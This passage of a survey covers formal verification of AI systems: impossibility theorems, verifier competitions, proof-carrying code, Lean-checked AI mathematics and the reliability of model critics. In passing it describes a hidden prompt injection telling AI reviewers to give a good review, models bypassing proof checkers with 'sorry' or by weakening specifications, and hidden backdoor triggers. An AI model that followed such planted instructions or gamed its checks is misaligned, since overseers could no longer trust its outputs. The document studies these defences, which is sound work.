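(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For n = 10, that means about 1,000 flaws on average and a chance of less than one in 10⁴⁴⁴ of having none. Some circuits still satisfy P because of their structure. For example, a circuit that negates every bit satisfies P, and its certificate is a single sentence stating that an input ending in 0 always gives an output ending in 1.

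ARC first considered circuits with one output bit and the claim that the output is always 1. A checker could handle that version by testing random inputs, without any advice. In the final version, only a fraction of about 2⁻ⁿ of the relevant inputs reveals a flaw in a random circuit, so sampling quickly becomes impractical as n grows.

Deciding whether P(C) is true is coNP-complete. Given any circuit D with one output bit, we can build a reversible circuit that takes three blocks of bits, x, y and z, and negates z exactly when D(x) = 0. The reversible circuit has a flaw exactly when D(x) = 1 for some x. If the checker had to reject every flawed circuit, the conjecture would therefore be equivalent to NP = coNP. ARC's actual conjecture is weaker because the checker may accept some flawed circuits, as long as they are rare among random circuits.

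A refutation would prove that NP ≠ coNP, and therefore that P ≠ NP, so it is likely to be hard to find. ARC hopes to explain the behaviour of neural networks through their internal structure, and a refutation might lead it to stop believing that such explanations always exist. But the conjecture could also fail for a technical reason unrelated to explanations.

If the conjecture is true, the advice strings would provide evidence for P(C) but not proof. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n without any recognisable pattern. The same estimate predicts one flaw on average and a 1/e (about 37 percent) chance of none. The checker must accept the circuits of this kind that happen to satisfy P, and ARC expects it to accept flawed ones for the same reason. These flawed circuits are very rare among random circuits, but a producer optimised against the checker could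 supply them.

ARC suspects that the conjecture, if true, can't be proved in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, because it may be impossible to rule out a circuit that satisfies P by chance. ARC still thinks that finding a particular checker that probably works is realistic.

Jacob Hilton of ARC has clarified that coincidences need an explanation only when their number is well beyond what luck would produce. For example, ten bits can specify 1,024 possibilities, so if each has a 1 percent chance of occurring, about ten should occur by luck.

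*Amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture*, a follow-up post from March 2025, shows how to strengthen the second condition under an additional assumption. Suppose the checker wrongly accepts 1 percent of flawed circuits. Being both flawed and accepted is an NP property, so a computer can translate any circuit C into a circuit f(C) that is flawed exactly when C is flawed and the checker accepts it. A new checker requires advice for both C and f(C). A correct C still passes, because f(C) is then correct too. A flawed C that the old checker accepts now passes only if the old checker also accepts f(C), which is flawed.

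The post assumes, without proof, that each such round removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining mistakes. Repeating the round would then make the error rate as small as we like, but the bound on the length of the advice grows very quickly with the number of rounds. The post's author is inclined to think that the conjecture is false.

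## Impossibility theorems about verifying AI systems

ARC's conjecture is about random circuits, but researchers have also proved worst-case theorems about neural networks. Theorems of this kind do not alone show that nobody can verify that an advanced AI system is safe, though several authors have drawn that conclusion from them.

### Neural networks with linear requirements

A neural network passes numbers through layers of nodes. Each node multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant, and usually applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves all others unchanged. A simple requirement sets a range for each input and linear inequalities that the outputs must satisfy. For example, an image classifier should give the same answer when each pixel's value changes by at most 2/255 of the full range.

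In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues argued that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a given requirement is NP-complete. Certifying that no such input exists is then coNP-complete. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), Sälzer and Lange found and repaired gaps in the proofs of both membership in NP and NP-hardness.

To show that the question is in NP, Katz and colleagues used the violating input as the certificate. But inputs are real numbers, and the proof did not show that whenever a violating input exists, there is one with only polynomially many digits. Sälzer and Lange instead record whether each ReLU node passes its value on or returns 0. Fixing these choices makes the network linear, so finding a violating input becomes a linear programme. Any linear programme that has a solution has one with polynomially many digits, so a flawed network always has a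 short counterexample.

The other half of the proof translates a propositional formula into a network. In a version with a single hidden layer, the formula "(a or b) and (not a or b) and (not b)" becomes a network that computes

|a − ½| + |b − ½| − max(0, 1 − a − b) − max(0, a − b) − max(0, b)

for a and b between 0 and 1. The two absolute values, which take two ReLU nodes each, add up to 1 only if a and b are both 0 or 1. Each remaining term is a penalty for one clause. At those values it is 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false. The output therefore reaches 1 exactly when a and b satisfy the formula. This formula is unsatisfiable, so the output always stays below 1. Without the last clause, the last term disappears, and a = 0, b = 1 gives 1. A method that could always confirm "the output stays below 1" would recognise every unsatisfiable formula.

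The original proof tried to exclude fractions in a different way, but its method allowed every number between 0 and 1. Setting every variable to ½ would then satisfy any clause with three literals, because three halves add up to more than 1, so every formula made of such clauses would have counted as satisfiable.

Sälzer and Lange show that the question stays NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. It also stays NP-hard if every weight and constant is zero, one fixed positive number or one fixed negative number. However, the question is in P if the number of ReLU nodes is bounded, because a computer can then try every combination of active and inactive nodes.

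### The 2026 competition

Each ReLU node is either active or inactive, so the number of combinations doubles with each node. ACAS Xu, a standard benchmark, consists of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 ReLU nodes, which allows up to 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. The best verifiers calculate linear bounds on the output that hold for many combinations at once. If a bound is too weak to prove the requirement, they split the problem in two, for instance by fixing a node as active in one part and inactive in the other, and try again.

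*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. Eleven teams submitted verifiers, up from eight in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 problems in the main track, each of which pairs a network with a requirement. It proved that the requirement held in 1,982 and found a violation in the other 1,182. These counts don't show whether proofs or violations are easier to find, because the mix depends on the problems that participants proposed and chose.

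The clearest figures on undecided problems come from tests that Konstantin Kaulen ran to select problems for the competition. He gave α,β-CROWN 60,000 problems about six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and it left 2,994 of them (5 percent) undecided. For one classifier the share was 14.3 percent. The verifier proved this classifier correct and robust on 60.3 percent of the test images, but the true figure is 74.6 percent if the classifier is robust in all the undecided cases. All six classifiers were trained to be provably robust, so the 5 percent figure may not apply to other networks.

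The competition requires a counterexample from a verifier that answers "unsafe", but no proof from one that answers "safe". Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs as a long-term goal, and the hardware competition made them mandatory in 2024. Without proofs, a wrong "safe" answer may go unnoticed unless another verifier finds a counterexample. A wrong answer loses 150 points and a right one earns 10. The organisers also know the answers to some of the problems in advance, including 100 random 3-SAT formulas, half of them satisfiable, translated into networks much like the one above.

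Even counterexamples can be ambiguous, because the requirement is exact but computers round their calculations. A network may violate the requirement when one program runs it and narrowly meet it when another does. In 2026 the organisers gave full points for a counterexample that missed the output condition by at most 10⁻⁴, but did not use it to penalise a verifier that had answered "safe".

### Hardness of perfect safety

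Yao (2025) argues in the preprint *The Alignment Trap* that mathematical barriers make it impossible to guarantee the safety of highly capable AI. One of the paper's theorems is that verifying perfect safety is coNP-complete. The proof turns a formula into a system that acts safely on an input exactly when that input, read as an assignment, satisfies the formula, so the system is perfectly safe if and only if the formula is a tautology. This argument is sound as long as a checker can quickly recognise an unsafe output. The problem stays hard for any error tolerance below 2⁻ᵐ, where m is the number of variables, because a formula that is not a tautology fails on at least one of its 2ᵐ assignments.

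Yao also claims that impossibility results for perfect safety carry over to every positive tolerance. The proof assumes that all systems that meet a looser tolerance also meet a stricter one, but only the reverse is true. An experiment in the same preprint contradicts the claim. Of 50,000 random linear policies, 0.372 percent had a hazard probability below 1 percent, whereas the claim implies an expected share of zero.

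Another theorem in the preprint is about a system with a hidden trigger that depends on a secret key. Yao argues that detecting the trigger would require breaking the cryptography. But the trigger in the proof fires on about half of all inputs, so the chance that 20 random tests all miss it is about one in a million. Cryptographers can hide triggers from efficient tests, but only triggers that fire rarely.

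### Complexity of single actions

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, preprint, April 2026) considers single actions instead of whole systems. A string x encodes an input, the system's output and a policy, and P(x) means that the output complies with the policy. Let T be a formal theory that proves only true statements and whose proofs a computer can list. Hasan proves that for large enough n, there is no x for which T can prove both that P(x) holds and that x has Kolmogorov complexity above n. He concludes that T cannot certify all compliant actions above a certain complexity.

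The conclusion does not follow. By Chaitin's theorem, T cannot prove the second half of the statement on its own, so the theorem gives no information about P(x). Suppose the policy requires the output to begin with 0. A fixed fraction of all strings comply, which meets Hasan's assumption that compliant strings are common. T can prove that each of these strings complies from its first bit, however complex the rest is.

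Hasan sensibly recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each action, but this conflicts with his conclusion. He defines verification as the existence of a proof in T, so if T had no proof for some compliant action, nobody could attach one. For policies that a computer can test on each action, T has a proof for every compliant action.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) makes the broadest claim, in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. This June preprint defines AGI as a system that can run any program and rewrite its own code. Rice's theorem rules out a general method for verifying such systems over unlimited inputs. For finite hardware, Gumbau Mezquita uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no program can list all the sentences of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. For any program,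 a sentence can describe the complete record of a run that halts. The negation of that sentence is true in every finite structure exactly when the program never halts, and no method can confirm this for every program that never halts.

Trakhtenbrot's theorem applies to claims about all finite configurations, however large. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search gives the right answer for one fixed configuration, but notes that it can take far too long.

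Gumbau Mezquita models self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its next version. Suppose that what the next version computes depends only on what the current one computes, and that the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe. Under one further technical condition, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next version has the same status, safe or unsafe, as the current one. This is Rice's theorem applied to a property of pairs of versions. The preprint concludes that safety can be certified permanently only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes.

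That conclusion is too strong. Suppose a system may rewrite everything except a filter that removes the forbidden string F. We can certify in advance that no future version will return F, even if the system keeps learning new tasks. The theorem does not apply here because this rule for self-modification never makes a safe program unsafe. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that restricting self-modification avoids the theorem, but says this sacrifices some capacity for self-improvement. In this example, the system loses only the ability to return F. No filter this simple can enforce a requirement such as "never help anyone commit a crime".

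The preprint also extends the argument about single-exception sorting networks. For any verifier that observes a system on finitely many inputs at each stage, some self-modifying system behaves well on exactly those inputs and badly on others. Gumbau Mezquita adds that every verifier that finishes must be limited in this way. But a verifier can also read the code and check an argument that covers all inputs at once, such as one that uses an inductive invariant.

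### Machines that always halt

Melo and colleagues defend the opposite view in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (*Scientific Reports*, 2025). According to Gumbau Mezquita, they argue that builders should restrict AI systems to machines that always halt and have a finite domain, because such machines can in principle be checked exhaustively. He replies that this settles the question for one machine at a time but not for all finite machines.

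Melo and colleagues are right that undecidability is avoidable, because a buyer who wants approval for one machine doesn't need a method that works for all machines. The general undecidability result matters more if the machine will keep turning into new ones. Exhaustive checking can verify a machine that always halts and accepts only finitely many inputs. Both conditions are necessary, because versions of Rice's theorem apply to programs that always halt but accept infinitely many inputs. Even then, exhaustive checking is practical only for the smallest domains, so a builder needs further structure that allows a shorter argument.

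### Five premises

To conclude from these theorems that nobody can responsibly approve an AI system, one has to assume that:

1. approval means certifying everything the system might do;
2. the system may be any program or circuit;
3. safety is an exact formal property;
4. no flaw at all is acceptable;
5. the verifier gets no help from the builder.

The premise that verification must cover all of a system's behaviour doesn't hold for a user who can check each output before relying on it. Running a ReLU network on one input and testing a few inequalities takes polynomial time, so the coNP-completeness theorem no longer applies. Rice's theorem doesn't apply either if the user sets a time limit for each run. But the premise is reasonable for a controller that runs unattended, or when the output is a program or a plan.

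Both theorems are about methods that must handle any program or circuit, but a builder can choose a system that is easy to verify. Ladner and colleagues describe two-level lattice networks, whose structure allows fast verification algorithms. They also describe Relusplitter, a program that rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify. Two networks with identical behaviour can therefore differ in how hard they are to verify, and an approver can insist on the easier one. A provable guarantee may reduce performance, though. In Kaulen's tests on one set of images, classifiers trained to withstand pixel changes of 2/255 classified about 84 percent of the images correctly, compared with about 57 percent for those trained to withstand changes of 8/255.

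The theorems all assume an exact formal property to verify. This assumption makes the verifier's task easier, because without a formal requirement a certificate would have nothing to prove. Yao argues that people use machine learning precisely when they cannot write down all the rules, so they cannot write down a complete safety requirement either. This is a serious objection to relying on proofs, but it is not a complexity theorem and would remain even if P = NP.

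In one of the competition's benchmarks, the formal requirement does not fully capture its purpose, which is for a classifier to recognise a question however the user phrases it. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier proves that a small network correctly classifies every point in a box around the lists for some reworded versions. A rewording that nobody generated may lie outside the box, where the proof does not apply.

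Yao argues that high-impact systems need an error rate of at most 10⁻⁹. But the hardness proof covers that tolerance only for formulas with at most 29 variables, which have at most 537 million assignments, and a computer can test them all. For larger systems, about 14 billion random tests drawn from the same distribution as real inputs would expose an error rate above 10⁻⁹ with at least 99.9999% probability. Deciding exactly whether the rate is above 10⁻⁹ can still be hard.

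Yao replies that capable systems search for unusual cases and that a single failure could be catastrophic. This is a good reason to want a guarantee for every input, but not to want one method that works for every system, which is what the hardness theorem rules out.

Unless P = NP, no fast method can decide, without help from the builder, whether any given ReLU network is safe. That theorem doesn't settle whether safety can be checked quickly when the builder supplies a certificate. The relevant conjecture there is NP ≠ coNP, which implies that some safe networks have no short certificate. Some safe programs with unlimited inputs have no certificate at all. But these results don't prevent a builder from submitting a system together with a proof that it is safe.

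### What the theorems rule out

No single verification method can be always right, always conclusive and fast for every system. For programs in general, no method can be both always right and always conclusive, even with unlimited time. For ReLU networks, checking every combination of active nodes is always right and conclusive, but no method can also be fast for every network unless P = NP. Gumbau Mezquita calls a similar result the soundness-completeness-tractability trilemma, and this part of the argument does not depend on the broader claims about AGI.

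An approver therefore has to accept some limitation. Exhaustive search is slow, random testing can miss a flaw, and α,β-CROWN leaves some problems undecided. An approver who rejects undecided systems will never approve a flawed one, provided the verifier is correct, but will also reject some safe ones.

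## Certificates delivered with AI outputs

An approver can require a system's producer to supply a proof that the system is safe, instead of searching for one. As with certifying algorithms, the approver then only has to check the proof, not trust the producer. The same arrangement works for a single theorem or program.

### Proof-carrying code

The idea comes from operating systems. Applications can run faster if they add their own code to the kernel, the core of the operating system, but one bad memory access there can crash the whole machine. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, proposed that the application should supply a proof that its code is safe. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) gives the details:

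1. The consumer, here the kernel, publishes a safety policy. It states which operations are allowed and what must hold before and after the code runs.
2. The producer compiles the program, adds invariants for its loops and proves a formula called the verification condition.
3. The consumer computes the verification condition from the code it received and checks that the attached proof establishes it.

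To compute the condition, the consumer works backwards through the program from what must hold at the end. Each memory read adds the requirement that its address is readable, and each branch adds the requirements of both paths. Because the consumer computes the condition itself, the producer cannot use a valid proof about a different program. If someone alters the code in transit, the altered code is still safe as long as the proof checks.

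Necula and Lee tried the method on packet filters, small programs that select network messages. The kernel checked each proof once, in 1 to 3 milliseconds. The filters then ran without safety checks and were faster than filters made with the usual methods.

Necula's main example is a hand-optimised function that adds up the integers in a list. The policy requires it to read only valid memory and to return an integer. A function that always returned 0 would also comply, so the proof shows that Necula's function is safe to run but doesn't show that it adds correctly.

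### Mathematical proofs

In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean can check a proof in the consumer's place. Someone first has to formalise the result by rewriting the theorem and its proof in Lean's language. AI models can now do this too. OpenAI said that an internal model took about 88 hours to find its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and that formalising and verifying it took another 17 hours (Mint, *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*).

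In August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, each on a long-standing open problem. Quartz (2026) reports that all ten came with Lean proofs, none containing "sorry", the word that makes Lean accept a step without proof.

On 6 October, OpenAI published a much larger set of 722 manuscripts, in 372 families of related results, that an unreleased model had generated after being given about 4,000 problems (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*). Many had Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors. In late November, about 42 percent of the main results had been formalised (Infobae, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, 2026).

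The first errors were found within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a wrong sign, which invalidated a central argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Alex Townsend of Cornell University said OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, number theory. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had been verified in Lean.

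Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly worried about the results without a Lean proof, because a specialist has to follow the whole argument to check them. OpenAI wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about an earlier set of research problems, that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. But a missing formalisation is only weak evidence of an error, because it may just mean that nobody has formalised the background theory yet.

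### Programs

Dafny, Verus and Lean are languages in which a programmer can write a program, its specification and a proof that the program meets the specification. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) collected 12,504 specifications in these languages for *A benchmark for vericoding*, which tests whether AI models can write the programs and proofs. One specification is for a function that adds two numbers written as lists of binary digits. If the inputs contain only zeros and ones, the output must too, and it must represent the sum of the inputs.

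The model writes the program and the proof together. A script looks for known ways of cheating, the language's own tools check the proof, and any error messages go back to the model. On most tasks, each model had five attempts. The results exclude specifications that failed a quality check.

| Language | Tasks | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | About 2,330 | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
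| Verus | 2,166 | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 2,361 | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

The table leaves out 4,006 further Lean tasks with weaker specifications, of which the models together solved 41.8 percent.

Part of the difference between languages comes from what the proofs must cover. Dafny's integers can be arbitrarily large, while Verus programs use machine integers, so their proofs must also show that no calculation goes out of range. Bursuc and colleagues think the models did poorly in Lean mainly because the Lean they were trained on was mathematics, not programs.

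The models in the test are more than a year old, and progress has been fast on the easier task of proving that an existing Dafny program is correct. On DafnyBench, a set of 782 such programs, the best result by a single model rose from 68 percent in June 2024 to 89 percent with Claude Opus 4.1. All the models together reached about 96 percent. Most of the tasks in the new benchmark still need fewer than 100 lines of code.

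The specifications came from verification benchmarks, programming exercises, and the documentation of mathematical software. The benchmarks already contained specifications, and Bursuc and colleagues deleted the programs and proofs. For the other two sources, models turned English descriptions into formal statements. Models also translated many specifications from one language into another, and a model compared the translations with the originals.

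Two smaller Lean benchmarks, VERINA with 189 tasks and CLEVER with 161, also test whether a model can write the specification. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) uses Dalek Bench, in which models complete and repair Lean proofs in an existing codebase. This task is closer to how engineers work than writing a single function from scratch.

### Models trained to prove their answers

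A user can't tell from a model's average accuracy whether a particular answer is right. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, therefore train a model to prove to a fixed checker that its answer is correct, possibly over several rounds of questions. As in any other interactive proof, the checker must be reliable on every input, but the model only has to give a right answer and prove it on most inputs drawn from some distribution.

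They tested this on greatest common divisors, for which a proof needs only two whole numbers. To show that 18 is the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198, the model can supply 4 and −5. The checker confirms that 18 divides both numbers and that

4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18.

Any number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18, so their greatest common divisor cannot be larger than 18. A wrong answer such as 6 has no proof of this kind, because every sum of multiples of 252 and 198 is a multiple of 18.

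Amit and colleagues trained small transformers, with 6.3 million parameters, on numbers up to 10,000 and tested them on 1,000 new pairs.

| Training | Correct | Correct with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Answers with proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards when the checker accepts | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers with proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

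The second model gave a correct answer without a valid proof on 38.5 percent of the pairs, so a rejection is poor evidence that an answer is wrong, although an acceptance is conclusive. Rewarding accepted proofs helped without further example proofs, but it took millions of training steps. Such training could favor outputs that exploit a checker's mistakes, but it is harmless here because the checker never accepts a wrong answer.

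Euclid's algorithm finds greatest common divisors quickly without AI, so the experiment only shows that a model can learn to produce proofs along with its answers. The method applies to anything that interactive proofs can certify, but each kind of question requires a separate model and a checker that someone has to design.

### What an accepted certificate leaves open

A proof can be valid even though its specification isn't what anyone wanted. In the task about adding binary numbers, the digits run from the smallest place value to the largest, so extra zeros at the end don't change the number. A program that appended a million zeros to every answer would still meet the specification.

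This problem is common in practice. Bursuc and colleagues inspected five random successes for each combination of language and source. Roughly 9 percent of the specifications were too weak, and another 15 percent were poor translations of the original. So in about a quarter of these successes, the model had correctly proved something other than the intended specification. Some specifications even allowed trivial solutions.

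A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found a different mismatch in the Navier–Stokes result, where the Lean proof does not correspond to the accompanying paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The mismatch therefore probably does not invalidate the claim, but a mathematician reading the paper cannot rely on the Lean proof to verify the paper's steps.

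Checking a formal statement is usually much easier than checking its proof, but the checker must know both the subject and the formal language. In September 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI announced a test with 68 open problems whose answers Lean can check. An existing project supplied 50 of the formal statements, and AI wrote the other 18. Epoch AI reviewed those 18 but cautions that its staff are not Lean experts and that errors may remain.

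The approver should also prevent the producer from changing the statement. A model that can edit its specification can replace the requirement with "true", which any program satisfies. In *Updates*, the pseudonymous blogger gasstationmanager (2026) warns newcomers not to trust an AI-written Lean proof merely because it compiles. The blogger's template stores the theorem statements in a separate folder and uses the tools SafeVerify and Comparator to confirm that the finished proofs match them. For the same reason, Necula's kernel computed the verification condition itself.

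The checker also has to be sound. Necula's consumer must trust the program that checks proofs as well as the safety policy. Lean reduces every proof to elementary steps that a small core program checks, while Dafny and Verus rely on an SMT solver, which is much larger. Checkers also have commands that switch them off, such as "sorry" in Lean and "assume(false)" in Dafny and Verus. These are useful for unfinished work, but a model can use them to get past the check. Bursuc and colleagues use a script that rejects these commands. They also expected that a model might open a comment in one part of a file and close it in another to remove the specification in between, but no model did.

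Finally, a proof about a program assumes a model of the machine that runs it and the inputs it receives. In the 1980s Jon Bentley published a proof that his binary search, a fast way to look up an item in a sorted list, was correct. In 2006 Joshua Bloch reported that the version he had adapted for Java failed on lists of about a billion items or more. The program added two list positions, and the sum could exceed the largest number that fits in 32 bits. The proof had treated numbers as unlimited in size, as Dafny does.

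The same limitation applies to learned components. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) presents proofs about small trained modules that answer questions about chains of statements. For each of the 23 successful training runs, the proof covers chains of any length, and Lean has checked nine of these proofs. One failed run produced a module that was right on all 3,000 random tests when it could run until it stopped. The module failed certification because it was too slow, and its answers were still wrong when the language model read them. But the proofs take the modules' inputs as given. Only measurement can show how accurately the language model turns a text into those inputs.

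### Advice, plans and essays

Most tasks people give language models have no specification. Suppose a model writes a plan for moving an office. A critic, human or machine, may notice that the old lease ends a week before the new one begins. Those two dates certify a flaw. If the critic finds nothing, it may have missed a flaw, and no proof can rule that out because nobody has written down exactly what "a good plan" means.

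The producer can still certify parts of the output. A plan can include a budget and a timetable, and a program can check that the budget adds up and the timetable has no clashes. References in an essay reverse the usual asymmetry. A copy of the cited page shows that a source exists and contains the passage, whereas proving that a source doesn't exist would mean searching everything ever published.

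Requiring such copies would address the growing problem of citations to papers that do not exist. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports on an analysis of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers, which found that one in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a nonexistent paper, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023. A real source may still not support the claim, so someone has to read it to check.

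Unlike a checker, a model used as a critic can also be fooled. Retraction Watch describes a paper whose authors instructed any AI reviewer to give it "a balanced but ultimately good review". They hid the instruction in a figure, in tiny type of the same colour as the background. Nobody knows how to guarantee that a language model will ignore such text.

Human critics don't check perfectly either. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the classical theory assumes a verifier who carries out every check perfectly, and that much research on verifying AI outputs makes the same assumption. Debate gives a second model a reason to look for flaws, but if that model raises no objection, it too may simply have missed a flaw.

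### How often model critics are wrong

A critic can miss a flaw or flag something correct. In 2024 OpenAI researchers found that CriticGPT, a model trained to review code, caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the model reported fewer of these nonexistent bugs than the model did alone.

Formal proofs allow more controlled tests because a separate program can check which ones are correct. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) gave 24 models proofs in a simple formal language and compared their verdicts with those of Athena, a proof system. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly judged 91 percent of its own proofs and 89 percent of those by OpenAI's o3. o3 correctly judged 92 percent of Gemini's proofs but only 81 percent of its own.

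Newer models may do better, but an approver still could not judge from accuracy alone how far to trust a proof in which a critic finds no flaw. Suppose two critics each judge 100 proofs, half of them flawed, and both are right 90 times. The first misses ten flaws and raises no false alarms, so a sixth of the 60 proofs it accepts are flawed. The second finds every flaw but wrongly rejects ten sound proofs, so all 40 proofs it accepts are sound. An approver who would rather lose a sound proof than accept a flawed one should prefer the second critic. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs* therefore also compares how often models accept incorrect proofs, both their own and those of other models.

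Models don't always give the same proof the same verdict either. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) had two open models, Qwen3.5-35B and GPT-OSS-120B, grade the same proofs up to seven times. As the number of gradings rose, the verdicts on a proof were less often unanimous.

An approver could use this by rejecting any proof that fails at least one of seven readings. If the model detects a certain flaw 70 percent of the time and its readings are independent, it misses the flaw all seven times in only about one case in 4,600. But if it also raises a false alarm in 10 percent of its readings of a sound proof, about 52 percent of sound proofs will be rejected. The readings are unlikely to be fully independent, because they come from the same model. If the model cannot detect a certain kind of error, it will miss that error in every reading.
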